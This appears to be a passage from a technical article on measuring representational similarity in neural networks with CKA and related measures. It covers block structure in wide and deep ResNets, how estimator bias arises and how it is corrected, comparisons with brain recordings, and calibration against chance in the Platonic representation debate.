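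These fractions differed much more between deep and wide networks than between two groups of 100 networks with the same architecture. A network's shape therefore affects which images it gets wrong, beyond the effect of its random starting weights. Making networks larger helped most on images that small networks often, but not always, classified correctly. Larger networks did worse on a few images.

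The ImageNet networks differed from a standard ResNet-50 only in the third stage. The deep version had 17 residual units in that stage instead of 6, and the wide version had 2.8 times as many channels. Overall accuracy was 78.00% for the deep networks and 77.97% for the wide ones.

Accuracy differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance at a 5% significance threshold. But most of the differences were small.

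| ImageNet classes | Number of classes | Wide networks (%) | Deep networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures and geological formations | 68 | 74.9 | 74.6 |
| Consumer goods | 62 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| Dogs | 118 | 81.6 | 81.6 |

Seashore, library and bookshop were among the five classes where wide networks had the largest advantage, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that wide networks are slightly better at recognising scenes. They chose the categories using one set of networks and measured the differences on another, so the results aren't simply due to picking the most extreme categories. The gap for consumer goods shrank from 0.41 points in the first set to about 0.3 in the second.

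A gap of 0.3 points is too small to matter when choosing an architecture. The differences on individual images are more interesting. Class explains only 11% of their variance, and it remains unclear what else makes an image easier for a deep network than for a wide one. The experiment compared only predictions, so it doesn't connect these differences to the block structure.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

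Depth also has different effects in different architectures. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compares ResNets with vision transformers, mostly after training on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. In a vision transformer, each image patch becomes a token, and attention heads in each layer combine information from different tokens. The standard version adds a CLS token, from which the network predicts the class.

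The ResNet heatmaps showed distinct stages, with low similarity between early and late layers. The vision transformers' heatmaps were much more uniform, and even their early and late layers were quite similar. When Raghu and colleagues compared the two architectures directly, the lower half of the ResNet's layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half matched about the next third. The transformer's last layers didn't closely match any part of the ResNet, probably because they mainly update the CLS token.

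Raghu and colleagues attribute the difference in the lower layers to attention. A convolutional filter in an early layer can only combine nearby pixels. In the lowest transformer layers, some attention heads attended to nearby patches while others attended across the whole image. Among subsets of heads from the first layer, the most local heads had the highest CKA with the lower ResNet layers, and CKA fell steadily as the heads became more global.

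Local attention seems to be useful, but large transformers need a lot of data to learn it. When trained only on ImageNet, the two largest types of transformer did not learn to attend locally in their early layers, and they performed much worse. But another test compared transformers trained on parts of JFT-300M with one trained on all of it, and a tenth of the data was enough to make the lower layers very similar to those of the network trained on the full dataset. The higher layers needed much more data.

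The uniform heatmaps depend heavily on shortcuts (residual connections). Raghu and colleagues found that shortcuts contribute much more, relative to what each layer adds, in vision transformers than in ResNets. When they trained transformers with the shortcuts removed from one unit, the heatmap split into two parts at that unit, with little similarity between the layers before and after it. Accuracy fell by 4% when the unit was in the middle of the network.

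In the toy ResNet, raising the variance of the input from 4 to 100 would raise the similarity between the input and the output of the second unit from 0.67 to 0.98, although the units would still add the same patterns. A uniform heatmap is therefore weak evidence that layers do the same thing. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) likewise warns that similarity between transformer layers may partly reflect residual pathways, and that two layers can have high CKA while encoding different features.

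Raghu and colleagues also looked at MLP-Mixer, an image network with neither attention nor ordinary convolutions. Regardless of model size, its heatmaps had a small block at the start and a larger one after it. It resembled vision transformers more than ResNets, so the contrast isn't unique to networks with attention.

Results for more recent models are mixed. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compared three transformers with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. It used information imbalance instead of CKA. This measure finds each image's nearest neighbour in one representation and checks how highly it ranks among the image's neighbours in the other. It is close to 0 if the neighbours match and close to 1 if they are unrelated. Because it uses only the order of the distances, a single high-variance component can't dominate it as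 easily as it can dominate CKA.

Mahaut and Baroni found that layers at similar relative depths usually matched best across models, as in the earlier CKA studies. Representations changed smoothly from layer to layer in the transformers but irregularly in ConvNeXt. Transformers also differed from one another, so architecture was not the only influence. iGPT, which was trained to predict the next pixel, had very similar representations at every layer, with an imbalance of at most 0.15. The representations in DINOv2, which was trained without class labels, changed much more across layers, and its late layers contained information that the other models lacked.

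### Tunnels in deep networks

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct follow-up to the 66-layer experiment. The researchers trained fully connected networks, ResNets and VGGs (convolutional networks without shortcuts) and put a linear probe on every layer. In each network, the early layers built a representation from which a probe could classify images almost as accurately as the full network. They called the remaining layers the tunnel. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, probes reached 95% of the final accuracy by layer 7. In a 34-layer ResNet, this took 20 layers.

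Adding depth to the fully connected networks only lengthened the tunnel, which always started at the fourth layer. Width had a weaker effect. The 19-layer VGG had eight layers before the tunnel at a quarter of the standard width, and seven at both the standard and double widths. The 34-layer ResNet had 24, 20 and 24 layers before the tunnel at the same three widths. Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that wider networks generally have longer tunnels, but these numbers support that only for the increase from quarter to standard width.

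The tunnel may be different from the block structure, although CKA scores between tunnel layers were also high in a fully connected network. In the fully connected networks and VGGs, the number of substantial directions in the tunnel fell to about the number of classes, whereas one direction dominates the block. The number of classes also affected the tunnel's length more than the number of training images did, while Nguyen and colleagues could produce a block just by removing images.

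The tunnel experiments also show that layers can lose useful information even when probe accuracy on the original task stays flat. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained new probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy was highest just before the tunnel and then declined. The tunnel layers kept the information needed for the original task but discarded information useful for the new one.

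Resetting the tunnel layers to their untrained weights also greatly reduced the original network's accuracy. This is consistent with the deletion experiment, because deleting a residual unit leaves its shortcut in place, while a layer with random weights scrambles the representation. A layer that doesn't improve probe accuracy still has to pass on the representation it receives. Shallower VGGs trained from scratch did about as well as the full network, as long as they had at least as many layers as the part before the tunnel.

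Similar patterns appear outside image networks. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. Two versions of TabPFN had clear blocks of similar layers, while two versions of TabICL had broader regions of high CKA. In the TabICL models, the vector for a given input differed more in direction between layers that were further apart, even though CKA stayed high. This is possible because rotating all the vectors together doesn't change CKA.

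Comparing networks of different depths by the highest score in each heatmap can mislead, because deeper networks have more pairs of layers and so more chances to produce a high score by luck. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one network many times and recording the highest score in each shuffled heatmap. After they corrected for both depth and width, most of the reported trend towards greater CKA between larger vision and language models disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* still found a trend in CKA after subtracting the chance score, but it compared layers at fixed depths instead of taking the highest score.

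## Why large networks show blocks of near-identical layers

All the layers in a block share one dominant principal component, which suggests that the component captures something important about the data. But the component differs between training runs, suggesting instead that it arises by chance during training. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the cause of the block structure by identifying which images produced the component.

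### A few images dominate the component

An image's projection onto a principal component measures how far the image's activations lie along that direction. Nguyen and colleagues plotted these projections for the CIFAR-10 test images in ResNet-164 (1×), a deep network with a block. The distribution had two peaks. Most images had small projections, but a few had projections orders of magnitude larger than the median.

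These dominant images looked alike within a training run. They had blue backgrounds of various shades in one run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. The same images were dominant in layers far apart within the block. In networks without a block, the distribution had only one peak, and the images with the largest projections differed from layer to layer.

This explains the two conflicting properties. When one principal component has almost all the variance in each layer, CKA is close to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components, each of which is a list of projections, one per image. If a few images have nearly all the large values, two layers score high when the same images dominate both, and low when different images do.

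In toy pair B, the layers share a direction with variance 100 that separates animals from vehicles. With 1,000 photographs, that variance could come from 500 animals at +10 and 500 vehicles at −10. Ten photographs with blue backgrounds at 100 and the other 990 at 0 would give almost the same variance, 99. CKA is 0.999 in both cases, so you can't tell from the score alone whether the layers agree about all the photographs or about ten.

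CKA falls to 0.0001 if the second layer comes from another network, in which ten photographs with white backgrounds are dominant instead. It would be about 0.24 if five of the ten dominant photographs were the same in both networks.

### Large activation norms

An image's activation norm in a layer is the length of its row of activations. Inside the block, the dominant images had much larger norms than the median image in a random batch, and an image's norm correlated strongly with its projection. The dominant images' activations also pointed in similar directions, since otherwise they would have produced several large components instead of one.

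Linear CKA is very sensitive to large norms. The Gram matrix entry for two images is the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle between them. If both images have 100 times the usual norm, the entry is 10,000 times as large as for two ordinary images at the same angle. CKA then multiplies this entry by the matching entry for the other layer. If both images also have 100 times the usual norm in that layer, the product is 100 million times the usual size.

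### Removing the images and replacing them with plain colours

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the dominant images cause the block by leaving them out and computing CKA again. The block disappeared in all three ResNet-164 training runs they examined when they left out the 10% of images with the largest projections. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

Dropping the images with the largest projections will reduce a component's variance somewhat, but it wouldn't remove a component spread across the whole dataset. In the animal–vehicle version of pair B, leaving out 100 animals would lower the variance only from 100 to about 99. In the blue-background version, leaving out ten photographs would remove the shared direction and reduce CKA from 0.999 to about 0.

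The number of dominant images varies between networks. In one batch of 128 images, the wide ResNet-38 (10×) had 14 and ResNet-164 (1×) had 2.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the background colour or another shared feature of the dominant images was responsible. They made plain squares by repeating the top-left pixel of each dominant image across the whole picture. These squares produced even larger activations than the original images. The network whose dominant images were blue responded strongly to solid blue and much less to solid white, while the network whose dominant images were white did the opposite. Solid green had little effect on either.

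The pattern also appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on Patch Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue. The dominant tissue images shared a clear pink background in one case and large dark spots in another. Solid pink squares again produced larger activations in the block's layers than the images the pink was taken from.

### The block forms early, but its images keep changing

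In a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, the first component began to account for most of the variance after about 30 training steps. Thirty steps is less than a tenth of an epoch at the batch size of 128 that Nguyen and colleagues normally used. The heatmap showed some structure by the end of the first epoch and changed little after epoch 20.

The representations took much longer to settle than the heatmap did. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier in training, especially during the first half, the layers in the block were very different from their final versions. The dominant images also kept changing long after the heatmap had taken its final shape.

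In a ResNet-164, one image that was dominant at the end of training had sharp drops in its projection and activation norms at epochs 120 and 240. The network's representations at those epochs were also very different from their final state. Someone using CKA to decide when a layer has stopped changing could therefore mistake a change in which images are dominant for a change in everything the layer represents.

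The differences between training runs also appeared early in training. Nguyen and colleagues attribute them to both the starting weights and the batches of images each network receives.

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) suggest a possible reason why networks amplify background colours so early in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked its response to a plain sky-coloured image. The norm of the network's features for this image grew rapidly at first and then slowly declined. The paper doesn't use CKA or discuss the block structure.

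Their explanation is that an untrained network already responds to a blue sky, though it can't yet distinguish a bird from a plane. Planes are the most common class with that background, so relying on the sky quickly reduces the error. Gradient descent strengthens this signal until the network learns better features. This would explain the early growth, but not why some colours stay dominant until the end of training in networks with a block.

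### Training large networks without a block

The removal experiment changed only the images used in the analysis, so it couldn't show whether different training would affect the block. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by randomly removing colour channels from the training images and varying their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, which makes background colour a less reliable signal. The block was much weaker in networks trained this way.

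They also designed a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, that penalises a layer when its first component accounts for more than 20% of the variance:

penalty = α × max(λ/‖X‖² − 0.2, 0)

Here X is the layer's centred activations for the current batch, λ is the part of ‖X‖² that lies along the first principal component, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the component exactly at every training step would be slow, so each step instead multiplies the previous estimate of its direction by XᵀX, which turns the estimate towards the direction with the most variance.

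The regulariser eliminated the block without reducing accuracy.

| Training data | Network | Standard training (%) | With regulariser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 (1×) | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38 (10×) | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 (1×) | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38 (10×) | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-224 (1×) | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-38 (10×) | 80.5 | 81.1 |

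Across all the networks tested, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.4 points on the small subset of CIFAR-10 and by 0.6 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, it rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, not much more than the reported margins of error.

Large networks can evidently perform well without a block, but it's less clear that the block does any harm. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the regulariser may affect accuracy in other ways. It also gave them an extra setting, α, to tune, and tuning an extra setting can produce a small gain by itself.

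Three other training methods had similar effects. Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes the outputs of parallel branches in the network, eliminated the block at every network size tested. Transfer learning, in which a network starts from weights learned on another task, and reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 both weakened the block, but it was still visible in the largest networks.

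The batch-size result may be related to another of Rosenfeld and Risteski's findings. In a VGG network trained with a very small learning rate, the norms of features like the sky kept growing instead of declining. They suggest that the back-and-forth caused by larger updates helps suppress such features. Small batches make updates noisier, which might have a similar effect, but neither study tested this.

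Networks trained with the regulariser, Shake-Shake or transfer learning were also more similar across training runs. This would be expected if standard networks share many smaller components but the dominant one masks their similarity in CKA scores. But these training methods may have changed the smaller components too. Comparing two standard networks after leaving out the dominant images of both would be a cleaner test.

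### A real feature or an artefact of CKA?

One interpretation of these results is that the block is a real feature of the network. Large networks amplify images with certain colours, which is visible in the activation norms without any similarity measure. Nguyen and colleagues favour this view and conclude that the block comes from simple but real properties of the dataset, not from noise.

Alternatively, the block could be an artefact, because a few images determine a score that is supposed to describe all of them. If the linear kernel alone caused this, the blocks should disappear with other kernels. Nguyen and colleagues tried a cosine kernel and an RBF kernel. The cosine kernel divides each inner product by the norms of the two images' activations, so it depends only on the angle between them. For the RBF kernel, they used bandwidths from 0.2 to 10 times the median distance between images.

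In a small network without a block, all the kernels gave similar heatmaps. In the wide and deep networks, the heatmaps differed considerably, and the linear kernel produced particularly strong blocks. But the dominant images affected every kernel in some way:

- With the linear kernel, the similarities among dominant images are so large that they determine most of the score.
- With the cosine kernel, norms no longer matter, but the dominant images still form a separate group because their activations point in the same direction.
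- With the RBF kernel, each dominant image is dissimilar to all the others, including other dominant images, because their different norms put them far apart.

When Nguyen and colleagues left out the dominant images, the blocks disappeared with every kernel, and the remaining differences between kernels were like those in the small network. Researchers who switch to another kernel therefore still need to check whether a few inputs dominate the score.

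Both interpretations are partly right. The amplification is real, but "near-identical layers" is a misleading description of it, because CKA shows no such block for the other 90% of images. The block also depends on the images used to compute CKA. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 kept their blocks when Nguyen and colleagues used CIFAR-100 images or slightly distorted CIFAR-10 images, but tissue images gave very different heatmaps.

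The 2020 experiments in which Nguyen and colleagues removed residual units from the block with little loss of accuracy are harder to explain this way. Every image counts equally towards accuracy, so those units can't have mattered much for most of the ordinary images either. A block can therefore be a sign of redundant layers even though its high CKA scores come from a small minority of images. Perhaps spare capacity causes both the redundancy and the dominant images. Deleting units from large networks trained with the regulariser could test this. If accuracy still barely fell, the redundancy would not depend on the dominant component.

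### Similar patterns in language models

The 2022 study mainly covered large networks trained on small datasets, so its findings may not apply to language models, which learn from far larger and more varied data. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used CKA to compare layers in the Pythia models and reported a pattern reminiscent of the block structure. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the first three layers were similar to each other, as were all the later layers except the last, but similarity between these groups was low.

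Brown and colleagues found that the middle layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model were unlike those of every other Pythia model of at least a billion parameters that they compared. They point out that this model's architecture departs from the trend of the Pythia family. In the image networks, blocks from different networks had low similarity because different images were dominant in each network. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a few pieces of text have a similar effect on the Pythia scores, so the resemblance to the block structure is only visual so far.

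## How the sample and the estimator change the score

A CKA score depends on the two networks, the choice and number of inputs, the number of neurons recorded, and the formula used to estimate HSIC, the quantity that CKA normalises. With few inputs and many neurons, two unrelated layers can score above 0.9.

### Why unrelated layers score above zero

Linear HSIC sums the squared covariances between each neuron in one layer and each neuron in the other. Two unrelated neurons have a true covariance of zero, but over a finite set of inputs the measured covariance is slightly positive or negative by chance. Squaring removes the sign, so these errors add up instead of cancelling out.

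Suppose two unrelated layers each have P independent neurons with variance 1, and a researcher computes CKA on n inputs. The squared sample covariance between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other averages about 1/n. The numerator of CKA sums this over all P² pairs, so it is about P²/n. The denominator uses the same sum within each layer, where the P neurons paired with themselves contribute about 1 each and the other pairs together contribute about P²/n. The score is therefore about (P²/n) / (P + P²/n), or P/(P + n).

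Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a slightly more precise formula from the statistics literature. For layers of equal width, it reduces to P/(P + n + 1). With 1,000 inputs, it gives these scores for pairs of layers that have nothing in common:

| Neurons per layer | CKA of two unrelated layers |
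|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 |

With a large number P of random neurons, an input's inner product with itself is about P, while its inner product with another input is only about √P in size. Both Gram matrices are therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so they look alike whatever the neurons respond to.

Neurons in trained layers are correlated, which makes the effect smaller. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average score when the order of one layer's inputs is randomly shuffled as √(D_X × D_Y)/(n − 1), where D is a layer's effective dimension. This is the square of the layer's total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of its principal components.

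For the four-image layers X and Y, the effective dimensions are 1.38 and 2, so the average CKA over random orders of Y's rows is 0.55. Their actual CKA of 0.69 is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. Of the 24 possible orders, 16 give 0.69 and the other 8 give 0.28, so a random order matches the actual score two times out of three.

### Unbiased HSIC and minibatch CKA

Much of the bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which compare each input with itself. Le Song and colleagues derived an estimator of HSIC that leaves the diagonals out, and Nguyen and colleagues used it for their heatmaps of wide and deep networks. Set the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero. Then

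HSIC_u = [S + T_K T_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2R / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

S is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices, and T_K and T_L are the sums of all the entries in each. R is the sum of the products of their matching row totals. The terms with T and R do the centring.

For the four-image layers, S is 64, T_K is −24, T_L is −16 and R is 96, so HSIC_u is (64 + 64 − 96)/4, or 8. Comparing each layer with itself gives HSIC_u values of 24 and 10.67. The debiased CKA is therefore 8/√(24 × 10.67), or 0.5, compared with 0.69 from the standard formula.

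Unlike standard CKA, this version can be negative. Over the 24 orders of Y's rows, it is 0.5 sixteen times and −1 eight times, so its average is exactly zero. A single score can still be far from zero by chance when there are few inputs. The typical size of a chance score for n inputs is √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.71 for four inputs and 0.0014 for 1,000.

Nguyen and colleagues needed the unbiased estimator because they processed the images in small batches. Their minibatch CKA averages HSIC, not CKA, over the batches:

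minibatch CKA = mean HSIC_u(K, L) / √(mean HSIC_u(K, K) × mean HSIC_u(L, L))

"Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?" estimates CKA from batches of 256 images, going through the test set ten times. It also proves that this estimate converges to the value for the whole dataset treated as one batch.

With the standard HSIC estimator, the CKA score would depend on the batch size, and adding more batches wouldn't remove this dependence. Two unrelated random layers of 1,000 neurons each would score about 0.80 in batches of 256, but 0.09 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at once.

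### Why CKA has no unbiased estimator

An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated random samples equals the true value. HSIC_u is unbiased, but CKA computed from it can still be biased, because CKA divides one HSIC estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio generally doesn't equal the ratio of the averages. For example, if a denominator is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, its average is 2, but the average of its reciprocal is 2/3, not 1/2.

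A better formula can't fix this in general. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example in which each neuron follows one of two uncorrelated response patterns, A or B. Every neuron in the first system follows A, while in the second a fraction p follow A and the rest follow B. The true CKA between the two systems is p/√(p² + (1 − p)²).

A researcher who records N neurons from the mixed system can learn about p only from how many of them follow A. The probability of each possible count is a polynomial in p, so any estimator's average is also a polynomial in p. The true CKA isn't a polynomial in p, so no estimator's average can equal it at every p in a range.

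"Debiased CKA" is therefore a more accurate name than "unbiased CKA". The correction is still exact for shuffled inputs. Shuffling doesn't change the denominator and makes the numerator average zero, so the average debiased score is also zero.

### Comparing networks with brains

Brain recordings often have few inputs and many measurements. Murphy and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with recordings of people looking at photographs. Some recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow in small volumes called voxels. Others came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. The researchers used 720 images for the fMRI comparison and 1,854 for the MEG comparison.

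The size of a brain region affects the standard CKA expected by chance. On average, the primary visual cortex (V1) had 997 voxels and a face-selective area in the left hemisphere had 112. With 720 images, the chance formula implies that random data of these sizes would give V1 a standard CKA about twice as high as the face area's when both are compared with the same network layer. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for evidence that the network resembles V1 more.

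Murphy and colleagues compared the networks with fMRI and MEG recordings, with the same recordings in shuffled order, and with random numbers. Standard CKA was high for random numbers. For fMRI, it was only slightly higher when the recordings were in the correct order than when they were shuffled, and for MEG there was no difference. Debiased CKA was about zero for random and shuffled data. It was slightly positive for correctly ordered fMRI data, but not for MEG.

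Only the debiased scores recovered a pattern found in earlier research, in which early visual regions match early network layers and later regions match later ones. This is a good reason to trust these scores more, although they were small. The MEG result is weaker evidence that the networks and brains share nothing, because the researchers tried only one way of cleaning up the signal.

Under standard CKA, shuffled brain recordings scored differently from random numbers. The chance formula offers a simpler explanation for this than the suggestion that CKA partly detects a general structure shared by all brain responses. Real recordings have a lower effective dimension than random numbers, and shuffling doesn't change it, so their chance scores are lower as well.

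### When neurons are scarce

Having too few neurons instead biases CKA downward. Neuroscientists usually record only a small sample of the neurons in a region. CKA's denominator compares this sample with itself, which includes comparing each neuron with itself. Those comparisons make the denominator too large and the score too low.

Xiong and colleagues show that with many inputs and neurons, the measured CKA is roughly the true value divided by √((1 + d_X)(1 + d_Y)). Each d is the effective dimension of the whole population's responses divided by the number of neurons recorded from it. Suppose two populations have identical geometry and an effective dimension of 50, so their true CKA is 1. Recording 50 neurons from each gives a CKA of about 0.5, and recording 200 gives about 0.8. Removing the diagonals of the Gram matrices doesn't correct this, because the neurons are still compared with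 themselves.

To avoid the problem of ratios, Xiong and colleagues studied the centered kernel distance (CKD) instead:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

The Gram matrices are divided by the number of neurons and centred. If they are then treated as vectors, CKA is the cosine of the angle between them and CKD is the distance between them. CKD² involves only adding and subtracting HSIC terms, so it has an unbiased estimator, which leaves out every term that compares an input or a neuron with itself.

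They also derived a limit on the estimator's variance. For n inputs and p₁ and p₂ recorded neurons,

variance < C × (CKD² × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂

The constant C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. With 100 images and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.03. Increasing the images to 10,000 lowers ε only to 0.02, while increasing the neurons to 300 per system lowers it to 0.017. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend using roughly as many inputs as neurons, if both cost about the same to collect.

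The complexity of the inputs doesn't appear in ε, which is surprising because many statistical problems require far more data as the inputs become more varied. Simulations with random networks, trained image networks and recordings from two macaques matched the predicted pattern. But C isn't known precisely enough to calculate error bars from the formula, so Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling the inputs and neurons many times and measuring how much the estimate varies, except when the distance is close to zero, because the method is unreliable there.

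A drawback of CKD is that, unlike CKA, it depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in one of two identical layers makes their distance greater than zero. Xiong and colleagues present CKD as a measure whose errors they can analyse, not as a better one. Their theory treats neurons as a random sample from a larger population, which suits brain recordings better than artificial networks, where a researcher can usually record the whole layer.

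### The training data are a sample too

The amount of training data also affects similarity, but by changing the networks themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained copies of a network on separate datasets that followed the same rule with different random noise. For a two-layer linear network, they derived the correlation ρ between the hidden representations of two copies. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and SNR the strength of the rule relative to the noise. Then

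ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) when α > 1

ρ = α × SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) when α < 1

When the rule and the noise are equally strong, ρ is 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls to zero as α approaches 1, then rises to 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.91 at α = 11. Near α = 1, the network can only just fit every training example exactly, including the noise, so the two copies mostly learn different noise.

Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks and in classification tasks with real data. They also found that a network with lower error on new data wasn't always more similar to its copies. They measured similarity by how well near neighbours in one representation predict neighbours in the other, because they consider CKA unsuitable for curved representations. In the linear network, each hidden representation varies along only one direction, so CKA would equal ρ² and have the same dip.

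### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks may represent the same images similarly partly because some of the images resemble each other. For example, two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, so many networks will place their representations close together even before training.

A single-neuron example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one neuron in each network has a correlation of 0.8 with the brightness of the images, and the two neurons are otherwise uncorrelated. The correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and CKA is its square, 0.41. The correlation is real, so neither more images nor a debiased estimator will remove it.

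Cui and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 by using regression to remove the part of each network's similarities that the inputs explain, then comparing what remains. Gröger and colleagues describe this as regression-style deconfounding. In the brightness example, regressing each neuron's Gram matrix on the Gram matrix for brightness leaves remainders with no overlap, so the score falls from 0.41 to zero.

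Whether to remove this similarity depends on the question. If both networks arrange images by brightness, their representations are alike in that respect, and the ordinary score correctly includes this similarity. The deconfounded score is more useful for finding out what training added.

### Does a result carry over to other datasets?

A similarity score applies only to the kind of inputs used to compute it, even if it is estimated perfectly. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, textures and medical images. They computed linear CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then measured how strongly the scores correlated between datasets.

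The average correlation was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the order of the model pairs carried over fairly well from one dataset to another, though the scores changed. Pairs with middling scores varied most. Results on medical images and on a collection of aircraft photographs agreed poorly with those on most other datasets.

The training objective affected consistency the most. Results were most consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. They were least consistent in comparisons between models trained to classify images and models trained to match images with text. Architecture had little effect, and model size had a modest one.

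Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model to particular categories, so its representations are less consistent on images outside them. This is plausible, but only image–text models had trained on the largest datasets, so the effect of the objective can't be fully separated from that of the training data. The researchers also usually took self-supervised representations from a different kind of layer, which they acknowledge could explain some of the difference.

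### Calibrating against chance

The bias from having many neurons and few inputs especially matters for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. Larger models tend to have more and wider layers, so their similarity scores could rise without any convergence.

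Gröger and colleagues tested this by calibrating each score against shuffled data:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle one model's inputs, so that a caption about a dog might be paired with a picture of a lorry, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

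For the four-image layers, τ is 0.69, the same as the real score, so the calibrated score is zero. When the published result is the highest score over all pairs of layers, τ is computed from the highest score in each shuffled heatmap.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. Layers had up to eight times as many neurons as there were inputs. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' capability. Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two representations after the best rotation or reflection. Neighbour overlap is the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common.

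| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Neighbour overlap has a chance level of 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of a layer's width, so calibration hardly affects its trend. CKA with a small-bandwidth RBF kernel, which depends on the distances between close neighbours, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They found the same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap when comparing language models with video models.

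Calibration by shuffling doesn't correct for similarity that both representations inherit from the inputs, because shuffling destroys that similarity along with every other link between the two representations. A calibrated score above zero therefore shows that the representations are related, but not that training made them so.

### The reply

In October 2026, *From Plato to Aristotle* argued that the calibration could have removed the CKA trend. The highest real score and the highest chance score may come from different pairs of layers, because chance scores are highest in layers with a large effective dimension, and these aren't necessarily the layers that match best.

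Suppose a small model's best pair of layers scores 0.30 and a larger model's best pair scores 0.36. The highest chance score for any pair of layers is 0.10 in the small model and 0.30 in the larger one, where it comes from a pair other than the best one. Calibrating with these highest chance scores gives 0.22 for the small model and 0.09 for the larger one, so similarity appears to fall with size. If the best pair's own chance score is 0.05 in both models, calibrating with that score instead gives 0.26 and 0.33, so similarity rises.

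The study tested this on four families of language models, using the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Trend in highest CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance score. In the other three families, the chance score grew at least as fast as the raw score, and the trend vanished, weakened or reversed. When the comparison instead used layers at a fixed position, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families.

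This is a serious objection to the claim that only neighbour relations converge, but it doesn't establish that whole representations converge. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically convincing trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score also unexpectedly reversed the LLaMA-1 trend. Normalising the activations differently changed the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

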